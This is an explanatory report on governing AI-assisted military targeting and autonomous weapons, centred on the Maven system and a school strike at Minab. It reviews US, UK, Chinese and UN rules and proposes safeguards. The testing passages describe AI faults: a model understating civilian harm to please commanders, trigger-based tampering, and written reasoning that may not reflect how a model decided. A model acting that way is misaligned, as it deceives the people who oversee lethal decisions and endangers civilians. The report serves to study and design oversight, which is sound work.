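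President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update it and required annual reviews after that. The new version has to fit a policy of faster AI adoption and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The memorandum doesn't use the phrase "human judgment" and mentions human oversight only when criticizing America's competitors. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggests that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still hadn't released the revised directive in late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

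President Trump's June memorandum may have removed a rule that did cover decision support. It rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". A framework published with Biden's memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to estimate collateral damage without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. Trump's memorandum calls for a new governance policy and a classified annex, so an equivalent rule may exist that the public can't see.

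### What Congress has asked for

Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons rather than limiting them. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024, the defense secretary must tell the defense committees within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires regular reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for 2026 requires notice when officials waive the directive's review. All three requirements will still apply in 2027. An incomplete report is harder for members of Congress to spot than a missing one. Because the reports follow the directive's definitions, they don't have to mention Maven.

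Some members of Congress want to prohibit certain uses of AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026 after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, would forbid the department to use AI to kill without human authorization, to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. As a statute, it would bind the Pentagon even if a new secretary wanted to drop it. But a rule that only requires authorization guarantees only that a person is involved. An officer could have approved the Minab target without opening the imagery and still complied. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

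### Britain and China

British policy, published in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising the weapon live or setting its limits in advance, so an officer could meet the requirement by fixing the area, duration and type of target before launch. This is more candid than the American wording because it openly accepts that human involvement may end before the weapon finds a target. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that applies across British defence and so covers decision support too. Both documents bind the ministry's own staff, and ministers can change them.

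Britain is also trying to make targeting faster. Its forces tested Project ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. According to Human Rights Watch, its promoters presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and double the army's lethality. The government's 2025 defence review promised a "digital targeting web" connecting sensors with weapons by 2027. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties in the British plans. He also criticizes the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Unless the ministry looks for civilian deaths, it will seldom discover cases where its officers' involvement failed to prevent them. For years it acknowledged only one civilian death from its air campaign against Islamic State, in which British aircraft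 dropped thousands of weapons.

China has said that weapons must remain under human control. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. The unacceptable kind is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, can't be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, any weapon that can be stopped after it starts would fall outside the category. Indiscriminate weapons are already unlawful, so China would give up very little that a competent military would want. The paper is a negotiating position and isn't binding. China has published no detailed internal rules like the American directive, so its practice is hard to compare with its diplomacy.

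### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its expert group has built its draft around "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgment", the word American officials prefer, with "control", the word most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want. "Context-appropriate" gives states much the same freedom as "appropriate" does in the American directive. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (Varella, 2025) describes how delegates were still arguing about the phrase's meaning in September 2025.

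The phrase's position in the draft also matters. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair moved it from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move implies that governments have to do something more, whereas they could have said they already complied if the phrase had stayed under existing law.

By July 2026 the draft had four practical measures to put human judgment and control into effect. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep that level of detail and proposed two additions. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which a machine would reliably spare civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The second would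 limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This would rule out attacks on a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning, which may be an ordinary bus again by the afternoon. It would also rule out attacks on the warehouse near the bridges, since only its contents make it military.

The text became weaker in September. IANS, relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors on the last day. They removed the requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and a provision for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The revision also removed references to explainability and traceability, which would help investigators work out why a system chose a target. The report kept the statement that compliance with the law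 requires human control and judgment, but without the parts that would have helped anyone test it.

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's review conference in Geneva then had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for one. A wider group of 50 states, including France and Germany, had called for a negotiating mandate in October, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Britain did not join them. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, gives a higher count because it includes states that are merely open to negotiating.

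A majority couldn't prevail because the CCW works by consensus, which lets any party block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed during the final night. Løvold works for a group that supports a treaty, but gives a specific account of the edits. Around 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays a report that the talks ended just before 5 a.m.

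The expert group has until the end of 2028 to write an instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that states will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss government called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief calling it a "glass half full or half empty". The pessimistic view seems more accurate, since the states that refused a binding mandate in 2026 can also refuse a binding protocol in 2028.

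The American government prefers voluntary norms. Russia says that existing law already governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence needs. The Associated Press notes in the ABC News report that both also want freedom to develop the technology. Their legal argument has some substance, because a weapon that kills indiscriminately is already unlawful and a treaty that only repeated this would add little. The argument is least convincing on how much human judgment is enough. Existing law doesn't answer that question, and their delegations removed much of the detail that could have answered it.

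Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did for the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. They could then set stricter rules, but the rules wouldn't bind countries that stayed out, which would probably include the leading makers of these weapons. Countries that joined could also leave later. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

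### Decision support at the UN

A treaty on autonomous weapons would do little to restrict the software used in most headquarters. Dorsey notes that the CCW talks have dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons. The draft she quotes defines such a weapon as one that engages a target "without intervention by a human user". If an officer approves each target, even after looking at it for only a few seconds, the system that suggested it falls outside that definition, so a military could avoid the treaty's restrictions by adding an approval step.

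The UN began to address this gap in June 2026, when it held informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI more broadly, as General Assembly resolution 80/58 had called for. These discussions created no binding duties for states. Human Rights Watch used the occasion to ask for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states had secured meaningful human control. That control would include limits on speed and scale that keep the work within what users can mentally handle.

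A moratorium would have stopped staff from relying on Maven's recommendations for the first day of the war with Iran. Depending on how governments interpret the phrase "as the basis", it might also stop staff from using software to find outdated labels on a target list, even though finding them could save lives. Governments could avoid this by exempting programs that can only remove targets or flag them for review. The bigger obstacle is that the states with the most advanced systems have shown little sign of accepting a pause.

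Summits on responsible military AI have produced broader promises, but fewer governments have made them. The Netherlands hosted the first summit in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit endorsed its final document, and the United States and China were not among them. A separate American-led declaration from 2023 has more than 50 supporters. None of these texts is legally binding. Human Rights Watch objects that their abstract language of "responsibility" can obscure duties that states already have.

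### Nuclear decisions

Governments have been more willing to promise human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to maintaining human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no comparable public pledge.

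The American-Chinese statement is narrower than the 2022 wording because it covers only the decision, while the 2022 wording also covers the work of informing it. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. His job was only to inform the people who had the authority to launch. Under the American-Chinese statement, a government could replace an officer like Petrov with software and still keep its promise that a person makes the decision, but that person would have only minutes to question the software's warning.

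None of these pledges is a treaty, and outsiders have almost no way to verify them. Satellite images can show missile silos but not the software in a command post. Even an inspector who examined the software couldn't be sure that the same version was still running later that day. The best reason to believe the pledges is that no leader wants a program to start a nuclear war by mistake, but fear of a surprise attack can outweigh that concern. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

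The US rule on human control of nuclear decisions has also become less clear. The framework that accompanied Biden's 2024 memorandum barred agencies from removing people from critical steps in a president's nuclear decision, but Trump's June memorandum appears to have rescinded that framework. Congress declared in the 2025 defense act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. That declaration is still law, but it provides for no inspections or penalties.

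### How a breach would come to light

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | All states, and individuals for war crimes | Military inquiries, UN missions and journalists; rarely a trial |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon staff | Internal reviews, inspectors or notices to Congress |
| US reporting laws | The defense secretary | A report that is missing or conflicts with other evidence |
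| British policy and JSP 936 | Ministry of Defence staff | Internal checks or a parliamentary inquiry |
| China's 2022 paper | Nobody | No procedure exists |
| UN mandate for 2027–2028 | The expert group, which must work on a text | No weapons rules exist yet to breach |
| Summit declarations | Nobody legally | Leaks or criticism from other governments |
| Nuclear pledges | Nobody legally | Leaks, defectors or an accident |

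None of these instruments gives outside inspectors a right to examine a targeting system. Outsiders can often establish what a weapon hit, as they did at Minab, but not who approved the strike or whether that person opened the imagery. If a rule requiring human judgment is broken, the evidence is usually in the armed force's own files and logs.

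## Safeguards for targeting and command

One person's approval at the end of the targeting cycle can't reliably catch an error that several offices have already accepted. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to control AI-assisted decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Researchers and former officers have also proposed safeguards for the stages before and after approval, but there is little public evidence of how well these work in war.

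### Testing the software and training its users

Realistic tests are meant to catch software that does well in a demonstration but badly in the field. According to 2024 figures that Military Times repeated, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. Image recognition has improved since, but a system with a good average score can still fail in particular conditions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention software trained on winter or European scenes that then has to find tanks in a desert, and software trained on sharp images that gets only blurry ones in combat.

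A good test needs many buildings whose use the testers already know. If the software makes no mistakes on 300 of them, the testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on similar buildings is below about 1 percent. To show the same for towns, farmland and desert, each in summer and winter, they need 1,800 buildings, 300 for each combination. Collecting them could take months, but the testers could then rerun the test on every new model overnight, as long as they kept the answers from the model's developers. The Pentagon could therefore test new models properly and still field them within 30 days if it built the test beforehand.

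*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls for stress tests on simulated "military ranges" that include time pressure and a risk of escalation. It lists faults that an ordinary accuracy test would miss. For example, a model may understate civilian harm because that is what its users want to hear. Testers could check for this by submitting the same building twice, once with a note that the commander is eager to strike, and comparing the casualty estimates. Tampering that makes a model misbehave only in response to a particular trigger is much harder to detect, because the testers don't know the trigger.

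The people who use the software need to know how it fails. *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends that senior decision-makers help test the systems they will rely on. A general who has watched the software mistake a clinic for a barracks will probably read its scores more cautiously. A later CSET report, *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), proposes a "responsible AI officer" in military units to record system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already record accidents. Those records would also be useful for training.

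The evidence for such training is indirect. The West Point cadets relied more on advisers that the researchers described as well tested, which suggests that people use information about reliability when they have it. Each unit would need part of an officer's time and perhaps a few days a year for the training. A busy commander could cancel it, and a defense secretary could waive the tests or cut the staff who run them.

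### Settings that expire

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the military to name one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended force. The military could also make a named commander accountable for the settings, which affect thousands of engagements at once. That commander would sign an order stating the lowest acceptable score, the highest acceptable civilian harm for each type of target, the reasons for both, and how many mistaken strikes the staff expect as a result.

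Anyone in command could tighten these settings at any time. Loosening them after an attack would require approval from a higher headquarters, and the looser settings would lapse after, say, seven days unless someone signed them again with new reasons. These rules are meant to stop a decision made in anger from becoming routine. After October 7, 2023, Israel's military leadership raised its own limits within hours, so requiring higher approval would probably have changed little. An expiry date might have done more, because the leadership would have had to justify the higher limits every week.

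Sometimes the danger really has grown, and a commander whose troops are under fire would need the power to loosen the settings at once, perhaps for 24 hours and only against the forces firing on them.

The orders would take a few hours of staff time and add no time to the review of each target. Limits on civilian deaths did stop some Israeli strikes, but no public trial has tested limits that expire. A government could repeal the rule. A headquarters could also get around it by demanding a fixed number of targets a day, so the orders would also have to forbid quotas.

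### What the reviewer sees

A date beside each label would show when someone last confirmed the building's use. It has to be the date of the last check against new evidence, not the date when someone last copied the record. If 2 percent of military buildings become civilian each year, as in the earlier example, about 96 of 1,000 correct labels will be wrong after five years, but only about 5 after three months. A command could refuse to list any fixed target whose label was last checked more than three months ago.

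Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder, he also called targeting a moribund career field that had withered while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. If he is right, the main difficulty with this safeguard would be finding enough people who can read the new images. Satellites are also needed for other tasks, and a commander short of images might waive the age limit, in which case the screen could show who waived it.

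The software's score also needs context. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can be wrong with high confidence and that tools to detect such failures automatically are generally unavailable. A better screen would add the system's test record (for instance, that 81 of 100 small-town buildings with scores near 0.94 turned out to be military) and list the evidence against the label. Displaying this information takes little work once someone has designed the screen, but the supplier or the program office could remove it in the next update to reduce clutter.

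Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, takes a stricter view in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He considers "black-box" methods a liability because commanders must justify their strikes and can't explain how this software reaches its answers. Taken literally, his standard would probably exclude most modern image recognition and language models. A milder rule would let people use such software for suggestions about where to look, but not cite its score as proof of what a building is.

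To reduce automation bias, a reviewer could study the raw images and write down what she thinks a building is, and how sure she is, before she sees the machine's answer. If the two answers differ widely, the target would go to someone else. Every participant in *What is Human in Judgment?* gave an answer before seeing the machine's, so that experiment can't show whether this order reduces errors. An armed force could test this during a month of exercises by showing half of its reviewers the machine's answer first.

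The reviewer would still know that the machine had chosen every building in her queue. Staff could fix this by mixing in buildings that the machine didn't recommend, along with known errors. Airport software similarly inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check. The planted cases would keep reviewers alert and let staff measure how many errors they catch. If one case in five were planted, 1,000 real targets would require 1,250 reviews. The software would have to block every planted case after review, since a fake target at a real address could get people killed. A unit in a hurry could defeat these safeguards by showing the score at the start, though a log would record it.

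### Fewer cases and a second check

The Arms Control Association reports that many analysts think shrinking review times increase the risk of error. A limit on cases per reviewer would protect that time. A limit of 30 targets per 12-hour shift would allow 24 minutes for each, and a list of 1,000 would need 34 reviewers rather than 20. Nobody has published a figure for how many cases a targeting officer can handle before accuracy falls. A command could use the planted cases to estimate one by gradually raising the load in exercises until reviewers began to miss more of them.

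Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that software which gathers information quickly will lead senior officers to underestimate the people and time that judgment still requires. Under a fixed limit on targets per reviewer, a commander who is short of reviewers has to strike fewer targets or ask for more staff. The commander could also suspend the limit or assign untrained people as reviewers, so reviewers would need certification from an outside body.

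Any target near homes, schools, clinics or markets would get a second check from a civilian-harm specialist, who would start from the evidence rather than the first reviewer's conclusion. The command has to use a separate map to decide which targets qualify. At Minab the target database listed the school as military, so it couldn't have shown that children were there. The check would be most useful in a dense city, but it would also take the most work there because almost every target would need it. A defense secretary can disable the check without changing any rule by cutting the specialists, as happened at Central Command.

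Rosen and Anderson-Samways go further and want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. Five reviews of five minutes each would take 417 hours for 1,000 targets. They might add little protection if everyone read the same summary and assumed that a colleague had checked the images. Repeated reviews did not protect the school at Minab. Crifasi wants doctrine to specify the decision points at which a person must intervene. Reviewing new evidence at each of a few fixed points would probably be a better use of the same hours.

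### Records, investigations and a pause

A useful log would record the model version, what the screen showed, which images the reviewer opened and for how long, and every change to the settings. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the military to keep the model's written reasoning in a form people can read. Because the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer, they suggest that the military make it a condition of purchase that a model's written reasoning reflect how it reached its answer. Storing all this would cost little compared with a cruise missile. A copy of the log should go automatically to an inspector outside the command.

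The Minab inquiry shows why the investigator should also control publication. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the inquiry would include interviews with everyone from the strike's planners to those who carried it out. According to Egypt Independent, Central Command received the findings in April, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes the pressure from Congress in July, but the Pentagon still withheld the findings.

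The official's explanation is a good reason to take a long time over an investigation, but it doesn't justify saying nothing in the meantime. American air-crash investigators usually publish the basic facts within about a month, long before they determine the cause. The Pentagon could do the same for strikes, stating what hit the building, how the building was listed in the target record and how old that record was. Investigators would need time and security clearances, and some facts would have to stay secret. The defense secretary could still block publication unless Congress wrote a deadline into law.

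Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, wants Congress to require an automatic pause when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. The pause would suspend the AI system in comparable missions and trigger an independent review and a public explanation. He takes the idea from software engineering, where teams may stop releasing new features once a service exceeds an agreed level of failure. He notes that the Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending AI systems when there are concerns about their reliability, safety or legality.

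Such a rule could have taken effect within a week of the strike on the school in Minab, when early assessments pointed to American forces. But suspending Maven alone would have left the old labels in use, and staff choosing targets by hand might still have struck the same buildings. It would be better to pause strikes on every target that shares the suspected fault, such as a label nobody had checked for years, whether or not AI selected the target. An outside inspector should decide when the pause begins, because commanders have a reason to doubt the evidence, which an enemy might also have a reason to fabricate.

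The House version of the 2027 defense bill is milder. Hudson says it would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage. That would bring software like Maven under the policy, but the bill would not stop anyone from using such software after a disaster.

### An officer who argues against the plan

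All these checks could work for every building and the overall plan could still be a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts courses of action for a commander's staff, and recommends using AI as a tool rather than as the decision-maker. That is hard when the system produces a finished plan in seconds and any alternative would take the staff all afternoon.

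One remedy is to assign an experienced officer to argue against the recommended plan. The officer would see the options the software rejected and build the best case that the plan will fail or do more harm than it is worth. The commander would then have to answer that case in writing. This would require one capable officer per shift and perhaps an hour for each plan.

The evidence on appointing an officer as devil's advocate is mixed. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people who truly disagreed with a group stimulated more original thinking than people assigned to disagree. Israeli military intelligence set up an office for contrary assessments after the surprise attack of 1973, but Israel was surprised again in 2023. Choosing an officer who already has doubts would probably help. Rotating the job would probably help too, because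 colleagues soon learn to ignore a permanent objector. A commander can still easily defeat the arrangement by picking someone who wants a promotion and may therefore avoid objecting.

The officer should advise the commander rather than units. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* warns that battlefield AI may already spread authority across parts of a force that make competing recommendations.

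### Central Command's changes after Minab

Central Command has adopted some of these ideas. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting in September, says that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system after the strike. Besides rechecking the intelligence behind a target, Maven can now help analysts work out whether a building's use is military or civilian. The command also added more open-source intelligence, such as public information about civilian activity near a target, and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

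These changes address the failure that killed the children at Minab more directly than requiring another signature would have. There are no public figures on how many outdated labels the new checks have caught or missed, and some defense officials and outside experts still fear that outdated intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes. None of the publicly known changes limits a reviewer's caseload or requires the command to publish its findings.

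Pentagon officials say that Maven can't remove a target or correct the military's authoritative databases. That restriction can guard against deception. An enemy could put up a web page for a fake clinic at the address of a rocket depot, and software that removed targets based on such a page would protect the rockets. But if an analyst accepts a warning and nobody updates the database, the wrong label can return on the next list. Each warning should therefore block the target and go to a named person at the agency that owns the record, and the block should stay until that person has resolved the warning.

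### When a second system is an independent check

People and software can catch each other's mistakes only if they make different ones. Suppose reviewers miss 20 of every 100 wrong labels and a checking program misses 10. About 2 in 100 will get past both if their misses are unrelated, but 10 will if the reviewers also miss every wrong label that the program misses.

When a targeting system and the program that checks it make the same mistake, the most likely cause is that they share data. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify and institutionalize existing failures without creating new ones. A program that checked a building's label against the database the label came from would do this, because the two would match even if the database were wrong. An independent check needs evidence from another source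 about what the building is now. It should also use a model with different training and not have access to the original system's answer.

By these standards, Central Command's new checks are partly independent. Open-source information comes from outside the military's records, but the checkers are the command, which runs the system, and Palantir, which builds it. There was even less separation in another reported use of AI, in which, according to Military Times, Claude ranked targets inside Maven and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. When the same model does both, its justification is only a draft, and a legal review still requires a lawyer to challenge it.

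Adding AI checks can also lead people to check less themselves. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco foresee officers who stop comparing sources because they believe the system "already cross-checks everything". Before the Minab strike, some Central Command staff already expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and a better warning system would give them more reason to rely on it. The screen could list what the program had compared, the date of each source and what it couldn't check, instead of showing a green tick.

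A command can directly measure whether reviewers and the program miss errors independently. In an exercise, it could plant 200 wrong labels, have the reviewers and the program check them separately, and count how many both missed. This would take a few days and would show whether the program was worth relying on as a second check.

### One building through the whole process

Suppose Building 14 stands on the edge of an enemy barracks. The target database lists it as a signals workshop, but a clinic took it over 18 months ago. Software like Maven estimates a 94 percent chance that the building is military. The minutes in the table are the staff time the safeguards add.

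| Step | What happens | Minutes added |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and training | Reviewers know that the software often misses a change of use if the roof looks the same | 0 |
| Signed settings | The score is above the signed threshold of 90 percent, so the building stays on the list | 0 |
| Dated label | The label is 31 months old, so an analyst orders a new image | 1 |
| Reviewer's own view | She sees parked cars, a ramp and no army vehicles, and writes "probably civilian" before seeing the score | 6 |
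| Disagreement | She compares her view with the score and sends the building for a second check | 3 |
| Second check | A civilian-harm specialist finds the clinic's opening hours online, matches them with the new image and stops the strike | 25 |
| Correction | The specialist reports the error to the agency that owns the record | 10 |
| **Total** | | **45** |

The image might take three hours to arrive, but the staff can work on other targets in the meantime. The signed threshold did not protect the clinic, because the score was wrong. The caseload limit helped only indirectly, by giving the reviewer time to notice the ramp. The officer arguing against the plan never had to consider Building 14, and would have asked whether bombing the barracks served any purpose. The log is useful even though nobody died, because an inspector can use it to find other buildings labeled from the same old survey.

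A clinic without a web page would have been harder to protect. The specialist would have needed a few days of video or a source in the town, and would have had to keep the building off the target list until the doubt was resolved.

Most targets would take much less than 45 minutes. Suppose every target in a list of 1,000 gets the date check and the reviewer's own view, 200 go to a second check, 20 need a correction, and reviewers also handle 250 planted cases at six minutes each. The extra work would take about 238 hours, or 20 more people working one 12-hour shift. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* quotes a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief that American forces struck 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. At that pace, the full set of checks would need about ten more trained people a day. The military doesn't have them in abundance, but the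 number is tiny for a force that size.

### Delay, rivals and incoming missiles

Delay can also kill people. According to Newswav, critics of the Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm said that the military already considered the law of war and that extra reviews hampered it in battle. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Some of that information probably concerned threats to their own troops. Another retired general, Ross Coffman, said that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were developing weapons that would fire automatically when they detected movement.

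Whether a delay is worth it depends mostly on what the target will do in the meantime. Suppose a rocket store supplies crews who kill an average of one person a day. Waiting three hours for an image to check the target's label would lead to about 0.12 deaths on average. If 2 percent of such labels are wrong, the check catches 80 percent of those errors, and a mistaken strike would kill 50 people, the check would save an average of 0.8 lives. It is still worth making if the commander values the lives on her own side five times as much as the lives a mistaken strike would take. Now suppose a launcher has an even chance of killing ten people in the next few minutes. Waiting would lead to about five deaths on average. If a mistaken strike would kill five people, the same check would save an average of 0.08 lives, so she should fire.

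The argument about rivals works the same way. An army that takes 45 minutes to return artillery fire will lose to one that takes two minutes. But a building that has stood beside a barracks for years will nearly always still be there three hours later, and a rival gains nothing by bombing the wrong building faster.

AI could free up time for these checks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that American air planners lock their target list 36 hours before execution because late changes disrupt the whole schedule. Matching aircraft to targets takes 12 to 18 hours, and they think AI could cut this to a few hours. It could also rework the schedule when someone removes a target late, so a reviewer could raise a last-minute doubt without making planners redo hours of work. A commander could use the saved time for better checks or for more strikes.

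The safeguards could still fail in a war with a major power, where missiles could hit the headquarters and jamming could cut off its reviewers. An army has to plan for that and should decide in advance which targets its units may attack without a second check.

| Situation | Time available | Safeguards that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Planned strike on a fixed site | Hours to months | All of them |
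| Moving launcher or troops under fire | Minutes | Tests, training, signed settings, a quick look at live video, logs and investigation |
| Incoming missile | Seconds | Tests, training, signed settings, logs and investigation |

A missile travelling at one kilometre a second covers 60 kilometres in a minute, which leaves a reviewer no time to write down her view. Patriot and Aegis can engage missiles automatically, so human judgment has to come earlier, when officers decide which speeds and altitudes identify a missile, which corridors belong to airliners, and when to switch the automatic mode on and off. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, so a sensible order might allow automatic fire while only missiles are in the air and require a person's approval once friendly aircraft return.

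If urgent targets need fewer checks, commanders will be tempted to call every target urgent. The exemption from full checks should therefore cover only targets that are moving, firing or about to fire. A fixed site like the base at Minab would not qualify. An inspector should also review a sample of the exemption's uses.
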